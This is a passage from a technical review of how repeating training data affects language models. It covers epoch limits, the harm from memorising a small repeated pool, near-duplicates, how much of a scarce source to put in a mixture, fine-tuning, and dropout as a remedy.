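Here s sets how quickly the features become fainter, and t sets how quickly they become less important to the answer. The first part shrinks with every pass as the model learns more features, while the second grows as the model fits noise. They balance at about R = U^(s/t − 1) if s is larger than t. With s = 2 and t = 1.5, the values used in the simulations, the useful number of passes grows as the cube root of the dataset's size. If t is larger than s, one pass already achieves the best possible rate of improvement.

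### How well does the theory describe language models?

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* reports training a language model with about 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, which ranged from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. The comparison run used 200 billion fresh tokens. For about the first five epochs, E, the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for one-pass training to reach the same loss, stayed close to the number of epochs.

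The researchers then recorded the epoch at which E fell to 75% of the number of passes. For U in billions of tokens, it was about

0.80 × log U + 5.21

If the logarithm is natural, this gives 3.9 epochs for 0.2 billion tokens and 5.8 for 2 billion. The increase is small and rests on five datasets that span only a factor of ten in size. Extending the line to a trillion tokens would give about 11 epochs, but that extrapolation is far too long to rely on. Even if it held, 11 epochs would be the point where repeats have lost a quarter of their value on average, not where the loss begins to rise.

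A more serious problem is that both the first proof and this experiment keep the learning rate constant, unlike normal practice. The paper acknowledges that the factor of log U comes from this choice. With a suitable decaying rate, a single pass already gets within a constant factor of the best possible error, so in the first model E has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Lin and colleagues use a decaying rate and still find that larger datasets support more passes. That makes rare features a more convincing explanation than the logarithm, though their result also depends on the values of s and t, which nobody has measured for a language model.

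Both theories also leave out most of what distinguishes a language model from linear regression. They assume the features are given in advance, whereas a neural network learns its features. They also use squared error instead of the loss on predicted tokens, and a simpler training rule than the optimizers developers use.

The theory and the measurements differ most on the effect of model size. In the theory of Lin and colleagues, the noise part of the error can't exceed a value proportional to N/U, so too many passes eventually harm a larger model more. A small enough model levels off without much harm, as Chai and Xiong's smallest models did. But once a model is large, the theory's turning point no longer depends on its size, whereas the measured turning point fell from 15.3 to 3.6 epochs as models grew.

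The talk on *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* lists the effect of model size on E as an open question. The language-model test can't be used to resolve it because it covered only one model size, so a larger corpus also meant more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong's sweep comes closer to separating corpus size from text per parameter, because it held the ratio at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. As the corpus grew about fiftyfold along with the model, the turning point on web text rose by only about half an epoch.

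## Why can repeating a small part of the data do disproportionate harm?

A model can memorise a small pool of text that is repeated often enough, and this seems to make it worse at predicting other text. In the best-known experiment, repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times reduced the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to about that of a model half its size. The run averaged only 1.1 epochs, because 90% of its tokens came from text that wasn't repeated.

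### Replaying a small pool

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90 billion were fresh and the other 10 billion came from repeating a small random sample of the corpus. The researchers varied the size of the sample but kept the repeated total at 10 billion, using for example 1 billion tokens seen ten times, 100 million seen 100 times or 10 million seen 1,000 times. They measured loss on held-out text that contained none of the sample.

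The harm was greatest in the middle of this range. A large sample seen a few times did little damage, and so did a tiny sample seen thousands of times. The 800-million-parameter model did worst at about 100 repeats, where its loss was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model trained on fresh text.

The harm is far greater than if the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing. Under the Chinchilla law, with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, cutting the training data from 100 billion tokens to 90 billion raises the loss by about 0.008 nats, while shrinking the model from 800 million parameters to 340 million raises it by about 0.13 nats.

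The number of repeats that did the most harm fell as models grew. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a 1-billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, the loss followed the usual scaling trend up to about 100 million parameters but departed from it in larger models, with the most harm at around 1 billion. Testing 122 repeats only on small models would therefore have missed the harm.

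The damage was greater when repeats made up a larger share of the training tokens. When half the tokens were repeats, the 800-million-parameter model at its worst performed like a model a tenth of its size. When 90% were repeats, its test loss fell, rose and then fell again during a single run, a pattern known as double descent.

### The memorisation account

Hernandez and colleagues explain the harm with some rough arithmetic. Suppose a model with 800 million parameters has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and one with 400 million has a loss of 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its training data perfectly, its loss there is zero. Suppose this uses up so much of the network that it predicts the other nine tenths only as well as the smaller model. Its average training loss is then

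0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is lower than 2.0. Training minimises the average loss over the tokens it processes, so it favours this trade even though the model gets worse at predicting new text. The same arithmetic shows why the repeated share matters. With a tenth of the tokens repeated, perfect memorisation would pay for a rise of up to 0.22 nats on the fresh text, but with 3% repeated it would pay for only 0.06.

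Memorising repeated data takes up much of a model's capacity only when the amount of repetition is moderate. A large pool seen twice is too big to memorise, and the model doesn't see it often enough. A tiny pool seen 1,000 times is easy to memorise and takes up little capacity. Between these extremes, the pool is small enough and repeated often enough for the model to memorise, but large enough to use much of its capacity.

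The harm peaked at about the point where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, which supports this account. But the experiment didn't measure how many parameters the memorised text occupied, and the researchers present the explanation as a hypothesis. Developers could track the loss on each repeated source separately and treat a near-zero loss as a warning sign.

### Damage to copying

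Repeated data harmed the models' ability to copy text more than it harmed their overall test loss. The group tested copying by repeating the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times and measuring the loss on the whole sequence. A model that copies well should have low loss on every copy after the first. With 3% of training tokens repeated at the most harmful frequency, several models copied only as well as models a third of their size, although their overall test loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. In one small model trained on 50% repeated data, further copies of the paragraph didn't lower the loss at all.

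Copying depends partly on induction heads. Attention heads draw information from earlier tokens. An induction head works with a second head to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The researchers scored how strongly heads attended to the right earlier token in random sequences. With 3% repeated data, this score dropped as much as if the model were about a third smaller. When the repeated share was higher, the score didn't consistently worsen more than the overall loss.

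The effect is easiest to see in a network with a single layer. The name "Potters" appeared repeatedly in a paragraph, so the model could complete later appearances by copying earlier ones. At each of the last three appearances, the version trained on fresh text gave the correct ending a probability above 97% after reading the first part of the name. The version trained with 10% repeats gave it less than 4%.

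This fits a shift from general rules to memorised passages, since copying works on any text, while memorising a passage helps the model predict only that passage. The group also tried to trace how the induction head in a two-layer model had failed, but couldn't tell whether it had become weaker or other heads were interfering with it.

### Would two repeats hurt a very large model?

The group marked out a harmful range of repeat counts, where the damage was at least half its maximum, and fitted a power law to each end. For a model with N parameters, the range runs from about

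4.2 × 10⁶ × N^−0.56 repeats to 5.1 × 10⁷ × N^−0.50 repeats

(The paper prints the exponents as 56 and 50, but only these values match its results.) This gives a range of about 43 to 1,800 repeats for a model with 800 million parameters, and about 2 to 120 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Hernandez and colleagues therefore warned that training on the same data only twice might significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that developers of such models should take care when repeating Wikipedia or books.

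This is a long extrapolation from models of about a billion parameters or less, and it assumes that every model trains on 100 billion tokens. That is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model but only 0.6 for GPT-3. The researchers noted that large models train on more text than this, which would probably reduce the harm. The individual fits were noisy, and a clear trend appeared only after they were averaged over five shares of repeated data. The researchers didn't test whether weight decay, dropout or early stopping would help.

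Galactica's 120-billion-parameter model kept improving over four epochs, which is also evidence against the most alarming reading. But there was no baseline trained on fresh text, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller harm from repetition.

### The same experiment at compute-optimal budgets

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) removed the main weakness of the earlier design by giving larger models more text. Its six models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and were trained on deduplicated FineWeb-Edu. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and most sizes were also trained with budgets from 5 to 80. A tenth of the tokens again came from a repeated pool, with up to 20,000 repeats.

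Validation loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. Many of the peaks were broad, and each setting had only one run, so the exact worst repeat count is uncertain.

These percentages look small, but each extra bit of improvement in loss takes a lot of compute. The group fitted a curve to the six runs without repetition at 20 tokens per parameter:

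L = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^−0.317

The fitted curve gives the compute that a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss. For the 344-million-parameter model at its worst repeat count, this was 67% of the compute actually used, so repeated data making up a tenth of the tokens had in effect wasted a third of the compute. On the same curve, losing a third of that model's compute raises the loss by only about 0.08 nats, or 2.6%.

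The waste grew with model size, from 19% for the two smallest models to 21%, 26% and 33% for the larger ones. These figures are approximate because the curve has three constants and was fitted to only six points. The evidence that there is a peak is much stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the waste.

The worst repeat count was about 1,400 for the smallest model, with a pool of 50,000 tokens, and about 155 for the largest, with a pool of 4.5 million. Across all the runs it followed

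worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96

which is close to 1/N. The amount of training text per parameter made little difference. For 800 million parameters the formula gives 66 repeats, not far from the 100 or so in the older experiment.

### Why the power law must break

The formula puts the most harmful repeat count at two for a model with 30 billion parameters and at one for a model with about 62 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues count a single pass over the data as one repeat, so a count of one means no repetition and can't be the most harmful setting. The contradiction arises because the most harmful pool grows roughly as N^1.84, while the tokens set aside for repetition grow only in proportion to N, so the pool would eventually need more tokens than the repeated tenth contains. The group acknowledges this and treats the trend as a sign that larger models can memorise much more,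 not as a tool for exact prediction.

The embedding table and the matching output table may account for some of the steepness. They make up 85% of the parameters in the smallest model but about half in the largest, so the rest of the network grew 34-fold while the total grew tenfold. Fitting the worst counts for those two models against the size of the rest of the network gives an exponent of about −0.6, close to the exponents in the older study. With that exponent, the worst count would reach two near 200 billion parameters instead of 30 billion. A reliable prediction shouldn't depend this much on how parameters are counted.

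### A regression model with the same peak

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced this peak in linear regression, using a model that receives only m of the inputs that determine the answer. The hidden inputs act like noise, which tends to average out over many different examples.

Copies of an example all contain the same noise. Ten independent examples contribute ten units of information about the visible inputs and ten units of noise variance. Ten copies of one example also add ten units to the first total, but they add 100 to the second, because their noise all pushes in the same direction. In the full model, with d examples seen r times each, the expected test error is proportional to

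1 + trace[(Cu + rCd)⁻¹ (Cu + r²Cd) (Cu + rCd)⁻¹]

where Cu and Cd are matrices that summarise the visible inputs of the unique and repeated examples. The r² in the middle is the shared noise.

With few repeats, the copies have little weight. When the pool is very small, the learner can fit the copies by distorting its predictions in only a few directions. Error is highest when the pool has a lot of weight and is too large to fit this way. In simulations, learners with a larger number of visible inputs did worst at larger pools, just as larger language models did.

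This result weakens the case for any explanation that depends on attention heads or other features of a language model. Damage to induction heads could be one form the harm takes rather than its underlying cause. But the regression model can't predict the size of the harm in a real network, because it has no layers, gradual training or tokens.

### Near-duplicates that only larger models recognise

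Developers can remove exact copies, but many documents repeat each other's content in different words. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that such documents act more like copies as models become more capable.

Researchers took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German and versions with missing words or odd capital letters. They compared the gradients, the directions in which each version would change a model's parameters during training. In weaker models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language. In stronger models, a document and its translation pushed the parameters in more similar directions than two unrelated English documents did.

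The group's theory turns this into an effective number of examples. If n documents express K different meanings equally often, and documents with the same meaning share a fraction ρ of their gradient signal, the effective number is about

n / (1 + ρ × n/K)

With ten documents per meaning, the effective number is n/2 when ρ is 0.1 and n/11 when ρ is 1. The same corpus could therefore contain less useful variety for a stronger model.

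Large corpora may also contain more near-duplicates than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues represented about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu as vectors and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour. This distance shrank steadily as the collection grew, then fell much faster than the trend beyond about 10 million documents. In a collection of machine-written text, the faster drop began at about a tenth of that size.

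The evidence that near-duplicates raise validation loss is much weaker. The group couldn't train models large enough to recognise them, so it used exact copies instead, drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Limiting the pool raised the loss only slightly for small models and more for larger ones. But each model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model ten times as large made ten times as many passes over the same pool and had a tenth as much unique text per parameter. The penalty formulas from whole-corpus studies predict rising harm here, whether or not larger models are better at recognising meaning. An experiment that varied the number of paraphrases or translations and measured the loss would test the claim directly.

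### Partial repetition with fewer repeats

Hundreds of repeats are rare in a well-cleaned corpus. Chai and Xiong studied the more realistic range of up to 32. They trained models with 45 million parameters on about 18 tokens per parameter, using web text, code or books, and took different shares of the tokens from a repeated subset. Every combination gave a higher loss than fresh text. The excess loss was proportional to

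f^1.63 × z^0.53

where f is the subset's share of the training tokens and z is (R − 1) × N/U calculated for the subset alone.

If f stays fixed, doubling the repeat count roughly doubles the excess loss, whereas under whole-corpus repetition the excess loss would rise more than fourfold. Multiplying the whole-corpus formula by f overstated the measured harm of repeating a small subset many times by a factor of about four. The roughly linear formula must also fail at far higher repeat counts, because it predicts that the excess loss keeps rising where the other experiments found a peak.

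In a broader set of runs on web text, the excess loss stayed within 0.01 bits per byte up to about

2.7 × f^−0.87 repeats

This allows about five repeats if half the tokens come from the subset and about 20 if a tenth do. Across models from 59 million to 2 billion parameters, the product of the subset's share and the repeat count at this limit ranged from 1.65 to 4.07. In Hernandez and colleagues' worst case for their 800-million-parameter model, a tenth of the tokens came from data repeated 100 times, so the product was 10.

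Checking the loss partway through training can give the wrong ranking of partial and whole-corpus repetition. Halfway through, models that took half their tokens from a subset seen 32 times were 0.116 bits per byte behind the baseline trained on fresh data, while models making eight passes over the whole corpus were 0.068 behind. By the end the order had reversed, with gaps of about 0.14 for partial repetition and 0.169 for whole-corpus repetition.

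### Spreading repeats over text and time

Two runs can have the same number of unique tokens and repeats but reach different losses. Chai and Xiong compared models that took half their tokens from a subset seen twice with models that took a third from a subset seen four times. In both cases a quarter of all training tokens were repeats. Concentrating the repeats on less text raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 18 paired comparisons.

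Diminishing returns are enough to explain the disproportionate harm. A model learns less from seeing a passage a third and fourth time than from seeing a different passage a second time. When the researchers applied an effective-data formula to each passage separately, it predicted a difference of 0.0046, close to the 0.0039 they measured.

The timing of repeats can matter far more than the order of the data within each pass. Researchers divided a corpus of 1 billion unique tokens into pieces called shards and trained models of 59 million to 511 million parameters on it. Some models went through all the shards before repeating any, and others saw each shard several times in a row before moving on. Back-to-back repetition raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the shards within each pass changed it by less than 0.01.

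Back-to-back replay also nearly eliminated the gap between the loss on unseen text and on training text, a common sign of overfitting. In the 511-million-parameter model with eight repeats, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte, even though the loss on unseen text was higher. The model had probably fitted each shard closely and then forgotten it as it moved on. A small gap therefore does not show that repetition is harmless.

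Chai and Xiong connect their result with *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), which studies schedules that time data reuse based on signs of memorisation. Ordinary multi-epoch training already spaces its repeats widely, because it doesn't repeat a passage until the next pass through the data.

### Why whole-corpus repetition can still be cheap

These results don't conflict with the finding that training for four epochs on a whole corpus does little harm. The table compares that case with the two experiments that repeated a small pool of data.

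| Run | Average epochs | Times the model saw the repeated text | Repeated text, tokens per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 8.7 billion parameters | 4 | 4 | 5 | Loss 0.5% higher |
| Hernandez and colleagues, 800 million | 1.1 | About 100 | 0.125 | Loss close to that of a 340-million-parameter model |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues, 344 million | 1.1 | About 155 | 0.013 | A third of the compute wasted |

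The small-pool runs average far fewer epochs than the four-epoch run, but they repeat a much smaller amount of text many more times. The value of z is 0.6 for the four-epoch run and about 800 and 12,000 for the repeated pools in the other two. The two larger values are too far outside the range of the penalty formulas to give a useful estimate of the loss, but they show how different the runs are. In the four-epoch run, the 8.7-billion-parameter model saw 44 billion unique tokens four times each, which was too much text and too few passes for it to memorise.

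Even the older study's formula agrees with the four-epoch result. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters, it predicts that the harmful range starts at about 11 repeats, between the four epochs that did little harm and the fourteen that clearly did harm.

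## How often can a scarce, valuable source be repeated inside a larger mixture?

A developer can repeat a scarce source about 15 to 20 times inside a larger mixture when training a small model for a long time, but only about five times when the model is large for its training run. Both figures come from models with at most about a billion parameters. The first is well above four epochs mainly because a developer with 50 million tokens of a rare language can't replace a repeated token with a fresh one in that language, only with a token of, say, English. Repetition is worthwhile as long as the repeated token improves the model's performance in the rare language more than the English token would.

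### Fifteen to twenty repeats

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 101 million to 805 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Each training mixture combined a scarce source with abundant general text that was not repeated. The scarce sources included German, French and Swahili web pages, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and web text that had passed a quality filter. They limited the German source to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens.

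They varied h, the share of training tokens taken from the scarce source, and measured the loss on held-out text of the same kind. If the scarce source has U tokens and the whole run processes D, the model sees the source

r = h × D/U times.

The best share of German in the mixture gives the model enough German text without making it overfit. The best number of repeats grew with the length of the training run and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both runs went through the German text about 20 times.

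English was useful here only because the German text was scarce. With about 60 billion tokens of German available, more than any run could use up, a higher German share always gave a lower German loss. Repeated text also didn't fully replace new text. Raising the German supply from 50 million to 1 billion unique tokens lifted the 539-million-parameter model's average on seven German benchmarks from 38.8% to 42.6%, with the best mixture used for each supply.

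All these runs kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so that the researchers could get many results from a single run. The best repeat counts may differ with the usual falling rate.

### A law for mixtures

Sedova and colleagues adapt the effective-data formula by discounting only the scarce source:

effective data = (1 − h) × D + τ × U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

The first term counts the general text, all of it fresh. The second counts the scarce text, where τ is the value of a new scarce token relative to a general one, and r₁ sets how quickly repeats lose value. For a fixed model size, the predicted loss on the scarce kind of text is

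L = E + A/(effective data)^α + γ × h

where the last term adjusts for the scarce source's share.

The formula shows why a mixture can bear so many repeats. Leaving out the last term, the best share is the one at which a further repeat is worth exactly one general token, which happens at

r = 1 + r₁ × ln τ

As an invented example, suppose that a new German token is worth five English ones and that r₁ is 10. The best number of passes over the German data is then about 17, when a repeated German token has lost four fifths of its value and is worth about as much as an English token. A developer repeating a whole corpus would stop much earlier if fresh German were available.

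The group describes general text as a regulariser, because a steady supply of fresh tokens keeps the model from fitting the repeated ones too closely. But the formula only counts general text as additional useful data. English could help by limiting memorisation, by teaching skills that carry over to German, or both, and these experiments don't show which. The formula also predicts that, at a fixed share, loss falls for as long as training continues, whereas the group's measured loss eventually rose when the share was too high.

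Using the formula is still much better than ignoring repetition. The researchers fitted it to the first half of each run, then used it to choose mixtures for the second half. In the median case, the best mixture would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer tokens, compared with 88% fewer when they counted repeats as fresh data. Predictions for larger models were less reliable. When the researchers fitted the formula to smaller models, the mixtures it chose wasted 58% of the tokens for the 539-million-parameter model with German data, and 24% for the largest model with mathematics data.

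The researchers also tested two scarce sources at once, Wikipedia and scientific papers, in a 101-million-parameter model. They chose the number of repeats separately for each source, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers. This beat the best mixture that divided the repeated share in proportion to the sources' sizes, so a developer may not need to test every combination. The exact counts mattered little, since a wide range came within 10% of the best possible use of compute.

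### Filter harder or repeat less?

Developers can sometimes choose the size of a scarce source. They can keep the best 5% of web pages and repeat them many times, or keep the best 20% and repeat them less. The better option depends on how long the model will train.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) made this argument with models that match images to captions. A common filter kept about a tenth of 128 million image-caption pairs. After 128 million training examples, accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher with the filtered data than with the unfiltered data. The unfiltered data did better beyond about 450 million examples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times. Under the group's formula, the best choice was the top 10% of the data for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% after that. The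 reasoning also applies to language models, but the numbers don't, because image-caption training of this kind compares each pair with many others.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, provide a version for text. They sort web pages into groups by quality and estimate how much information a model gains from each group:

information = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λ × R/log K))

Here M is the number of unique tokens taken from the group, R is how many times the model sees them, and K is the length of the whole run in tokens. The value of a token, f, falls by a factor of about 2.5 from each group to the next. The constant λ is higher for larger models, which exhaust a text sooner. The predicted loss is proportional to the sum of the information from all the groups, raised to the power −0.044.

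The next table applies their recommendations to a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of source text. The percentages are shares of the training tokens, and the number of passes over each group follows from its size.

| Training tokens | Best 5% of pages (25 billion tokens) | Next 15% (75 billion) | Next 20% (100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 55%, 6.6 passes | 44%, 1.8 passes | under 1% |
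| 500 billion | 50%, 9.9 passes | 49%, 3.3 passes | 1% |
| 800 billion | 44%, 14.0 passes | 43%, 4.6 passes | 13%, 1.0 pass |
| 1 trillion | 40%, 15.8 passes | 39%, 5.2 passes | 21%, 2.1 passes |

The best filter keeps roughly the top 20% of pages for up to 500 billion training tokens, and the top 40% by 800 billion. A new token from the third group is worth about a sixth of a new token from the first, but by 800 billion tokens, repetition has reduced the value of the better pages enough to make the third group worth adding, though the best pages are still repeated the most.

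Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters and runs of up to 425 billion tokens, and its average error was 0.15%. The last three rows of the table are therefore extrapolations. The loss is measured on the models' answers to five benchmarks, not on held-out web text. The exact shares deserve little weight, because a 10% change in information changes the predicted loss by only about 0.4%. But Liu and colleagues also trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on a recommended mixture, with ten passes over the best pages and about three over the next group, and this mixture beat the standard ones they compared it with.

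Sedova and colleagues measured the same shift directly in models with about 100 million parameters. For short runs, pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles of quality gave the lowest loss. After about 5 billion training tokens, a broader band that started at the 90th percentile did better. With five times as much text in every band, the switch happened at about 14 billion tokens, and with ten times as much, it didn't happen within 30 billion. When they cut all the filtered sets to the same size, the strictest filter always did best, so broader filters had been better only because they supplied more text.

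### How far can strict filtering go?

Strictly filtered data can remain the better choice even when it is repeated many times. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten epochs over DCLM-baseline, a strictly filtered web corpus, with one epoch over the source corpus, which is ten times larger. The filtered text gave better results on 22 tasks at every compute budget they tested, as long as they raised weight decay. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, making this some of the largest-scale evidence on repetition.

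Ten passes were still worse than one pass over ten times as much text of the same quality. In the largest models, the task score fell from 0.550 to 0.523 even with better-chosen weight decay. Better text also didn't seem to lose value more slowly when repeated. All three corpora showed similar diminishing returns, so the filtered text did better because it started with a higher value per token.

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of copies of each document. When they chose 138 billion tokens from a pool of 3.8 trillion, taking the highest-quality documents once each worked best. When the pool had only 280 billion tokens and good text was running short, repeating documents worked better, with more copies of the higher-quality ones.

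In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) found a similar advantage for strict filtering of German text. They trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. About 3.6 passes over 28 billion carefully filtered tokens gave an average benchmark score of 39.2, compared with 34.4 for one pass over a random sample of web text. But 4.8 passes over a different filtered set gave only 33.1. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models used to filter that set, so a small corpus is worth repeating only if the filter has selected better text.

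*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), by contrast, reports that models trained on unfiltered web text reached a lower average loss than models trained on filtered versions, once both the model and the training run were large enough. Larger models reached that point earlier. The findings may differ partly because the evidence for strict filters comes mostly from benchmarks rather than loss. Filters often favour educational pages, which resemble benchmark questions more than ordinary web text does.

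### Why small trial runs choose the wrong mixture

Developers often choose a mixture by testing several in short runs and using the best one in the final run. When one source is scarce, this can fail badly, because the short runs repeat it much less. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem by mixing FineWeb with WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles.

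For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which the model saw about five times. In a trial with a sixteenth as many tokens, the best mixture was 100% WikiText, which required only two passes over the dataset. Using that mixture in the 3.74-billion-token run would have required 32 passes.

Shrinking the scarce source in proportion to the run corrects this. If a trial uses a sixteenth of the training tokens, it should also use a sixteenth of WikiText, or about 7 million tokens. A 15% share then gives five passes in both the trial and the final run. With this change, the trial's best share was within 0.10 of the true one, instead of 0.85 away. For PubMed abstracts, the change reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15.

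An error of 0.10 is still large when the best share is only 0.15. The correction keeps the number of repeats the same but leaves the model with a sixteenth as much unique text per parameter, which makes each repeat more harmful. Corrected trials should therefore tend to underestimate the best share of the scarce source. This happened when Zhou and colleagues mixed both scarce sources with FineWeb. For a model with 757 million parameters, a single corrected trial put the combined share of the scarce sources at 15%, while the best was 35%. They recovered the best mixture by adding a second trial, twice as long, and extrapolating from the two.

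The correction gave worse results for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 repeats of WikiText, and a sixteenth of the articles was too little text to repeat that often. Extrapolating from several ordinary trials also works but uses more tokens. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, extrapolating from trials of two lengths gave an error of 0.09 and used 19% as many tokens as the final run for each mixture tested, compared with 6% for one corrected trial.

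As a simpler safeguard, *Olmix* (2026) recommends capping the number of repeats when calculating the mixture. Without a cap, a method that assumes unlimited data might give code 40% of the training tokens when code makes up only 5% of the available text, and so repeat it eight times.

The two sets of experiments also show why 15 to 20 repeats isn't a general rule. The repeat counts below follow from the best shares and the source sizes.

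| Study | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Best share of scarce source | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues, German | 101 million | 100 | 9.5% | 19 |
| Sedova and colleagues, German | 539 million | 100 | 1.9% | 20 |
| Zhou and colleagues, WikiText | 30 million | 125 | 75% | 24 |
| Zhou and colleagues, WikiText | 124 million | 30 | 35% | 11 |
| Zhou and colleagues, WikiText | 757 million | 5 | 15% | 5 |
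| Zhou and colleagues, WikiText | 1.17 billion | 3 | 15% | 5 |

The studies used different sources and training methods, but their results agree fairly well after accounting for the length of training. Models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter did best with about 20 repeats, and those trained on only a few tokens per parameter did best with about five. Many current models train on well over 100 tokens per parameter, which favours about 20 repeats, but neither study tested models anywhere near that large.

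### Code wears out sooner than prose

How often a source can be repeated depends on the kind of text, so a single cap would not suit every source. Chai and Xiong found that repetition starts to hurt sooner on text with low unigram entropy, such as code, than on prose. The difference is clearest after many passes. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, twelve epochs on web text gave a lower loss than one at every model size, by 0.014 to 0.043 bits per byte. On GitHub code, twelve epochs gave a higher loss than one, by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte.

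Entropy depends on how a tokenizer divides the text, but ranking the sources by how far their text can be compressed gave the same order. A developer could therefore estimate which sources need a lower cap on repetition before training a model. How much lower is less clear, because code and web text differed only slightly when half of the training tokens came from a repeated subset.

### Repetition after pretraining

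Scarce data is also common in fine-tuning, where developers train a base model on a small set of specialised examples. They usually train on those examples alone. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* shows that mixing in general text can improve performance on the specialised task itself. "Replay" here means fresh samples of the earlier kind of text, so the model sees only the specialised data repeatedly.

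In the controlled experiments, models with 150 million parameters were trained on 4 billion tokens in total, including repeated passes over 4 million specialised tokens. Adding general text during fine-tuning, known as replay, lowered the loss on mathematics, code and instruction-following. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much specialised data to reach the same loss. Replay helped most when the models hadn't seen the specialised data during pretraining, and it no longer helped when three quarters of that data appeared in pretraining.

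The method also raised existing 8-billion-parameter models' success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and their accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. This fits the pretraining results, where general text also made a scarce source more useful.

Much heavier repetition can help when the examples are long demonstrations of reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, for 51,200 steps with one example per step, using either a single pass over 51,200 examples or many passes over fewer. On two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, 128 passes over 400 examples beat the single pass by 12 to 26 percentage points.

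The average score rose from 17.2% after one epoch to 38.8% after 32, then levelled off. By then the model predicted every token of its training examples correctly. Validation loss kept rising while the model's answers improved, so it would have been a poor guide to when to stop training. The researchers suggest stopping when the model has memorised the examples.

Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. It finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32. Demonstrations with wrong final answers worked about as well as those with correct ones. Both results suggest that the model was learning to carry out and conclude a long chain of reasoning, using knowledge it already had from pretraining, though Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open.

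Repetition still helped smaller models only up to a limit. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 8.4% after one epoch and 29.1% after eight, but only 12.4% after 128.

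## How far do weight decay, dropout and ensembles delay overfitting?

Strong weight decay roughly doubles the number of useful epochs over a small corpus, and averaging the predictions of several models lets each model train even longer. Dropout also limits the damage from heavy repetition. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on at most 1.6 billion unique tokens. Dropout and strong weight decay make a model worse when fresh text is plentiful, so they are worth using only when text is scarce.

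### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets a random share, often 10%, of the network's internal values to zero. After training, the whole network is active. Since any part of the network may be missing at a given training step, the model can't easily store a passage in one combination of parts.

Xue and colleagues tested dropout on their smallest T5 model, which they trained for 256 passes over 134 million tokens. The table gives the model's accuracy at filling in held-out text.

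| Training text | Regularisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | None | 64.5% |
| Fresh | Dropout | 63.6% |
| Repeated | None | 61.7% |
| Repeated | Dropout | 62.9% |
| Repeated | Dropout and DropPath | 63.0% |
| Repeated | Dropout and label smoothing | 62.6% |
| Repeated | Dropout and weight decay | Training failed |

Dropout recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost to repetition. Adding DropPath, which skips whole layers at random, recovered almost nothing more, and adding label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less certain of the correct answer, made the result slightly worse. Neither was tested without dropout. The weight-decay run failed numerically, so the experiment doesn't show whether weight decay helps.

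On fresh text, dropout lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Xue and colleagues suspect that this is why GPT-3, Chinchilla and most other models with over 10 billion parameters did not use it. Galactica did, and Xue and colleagues suggest that dropout, more than the quality of its scientific text, let its largest model train for four epochs without overfitting.

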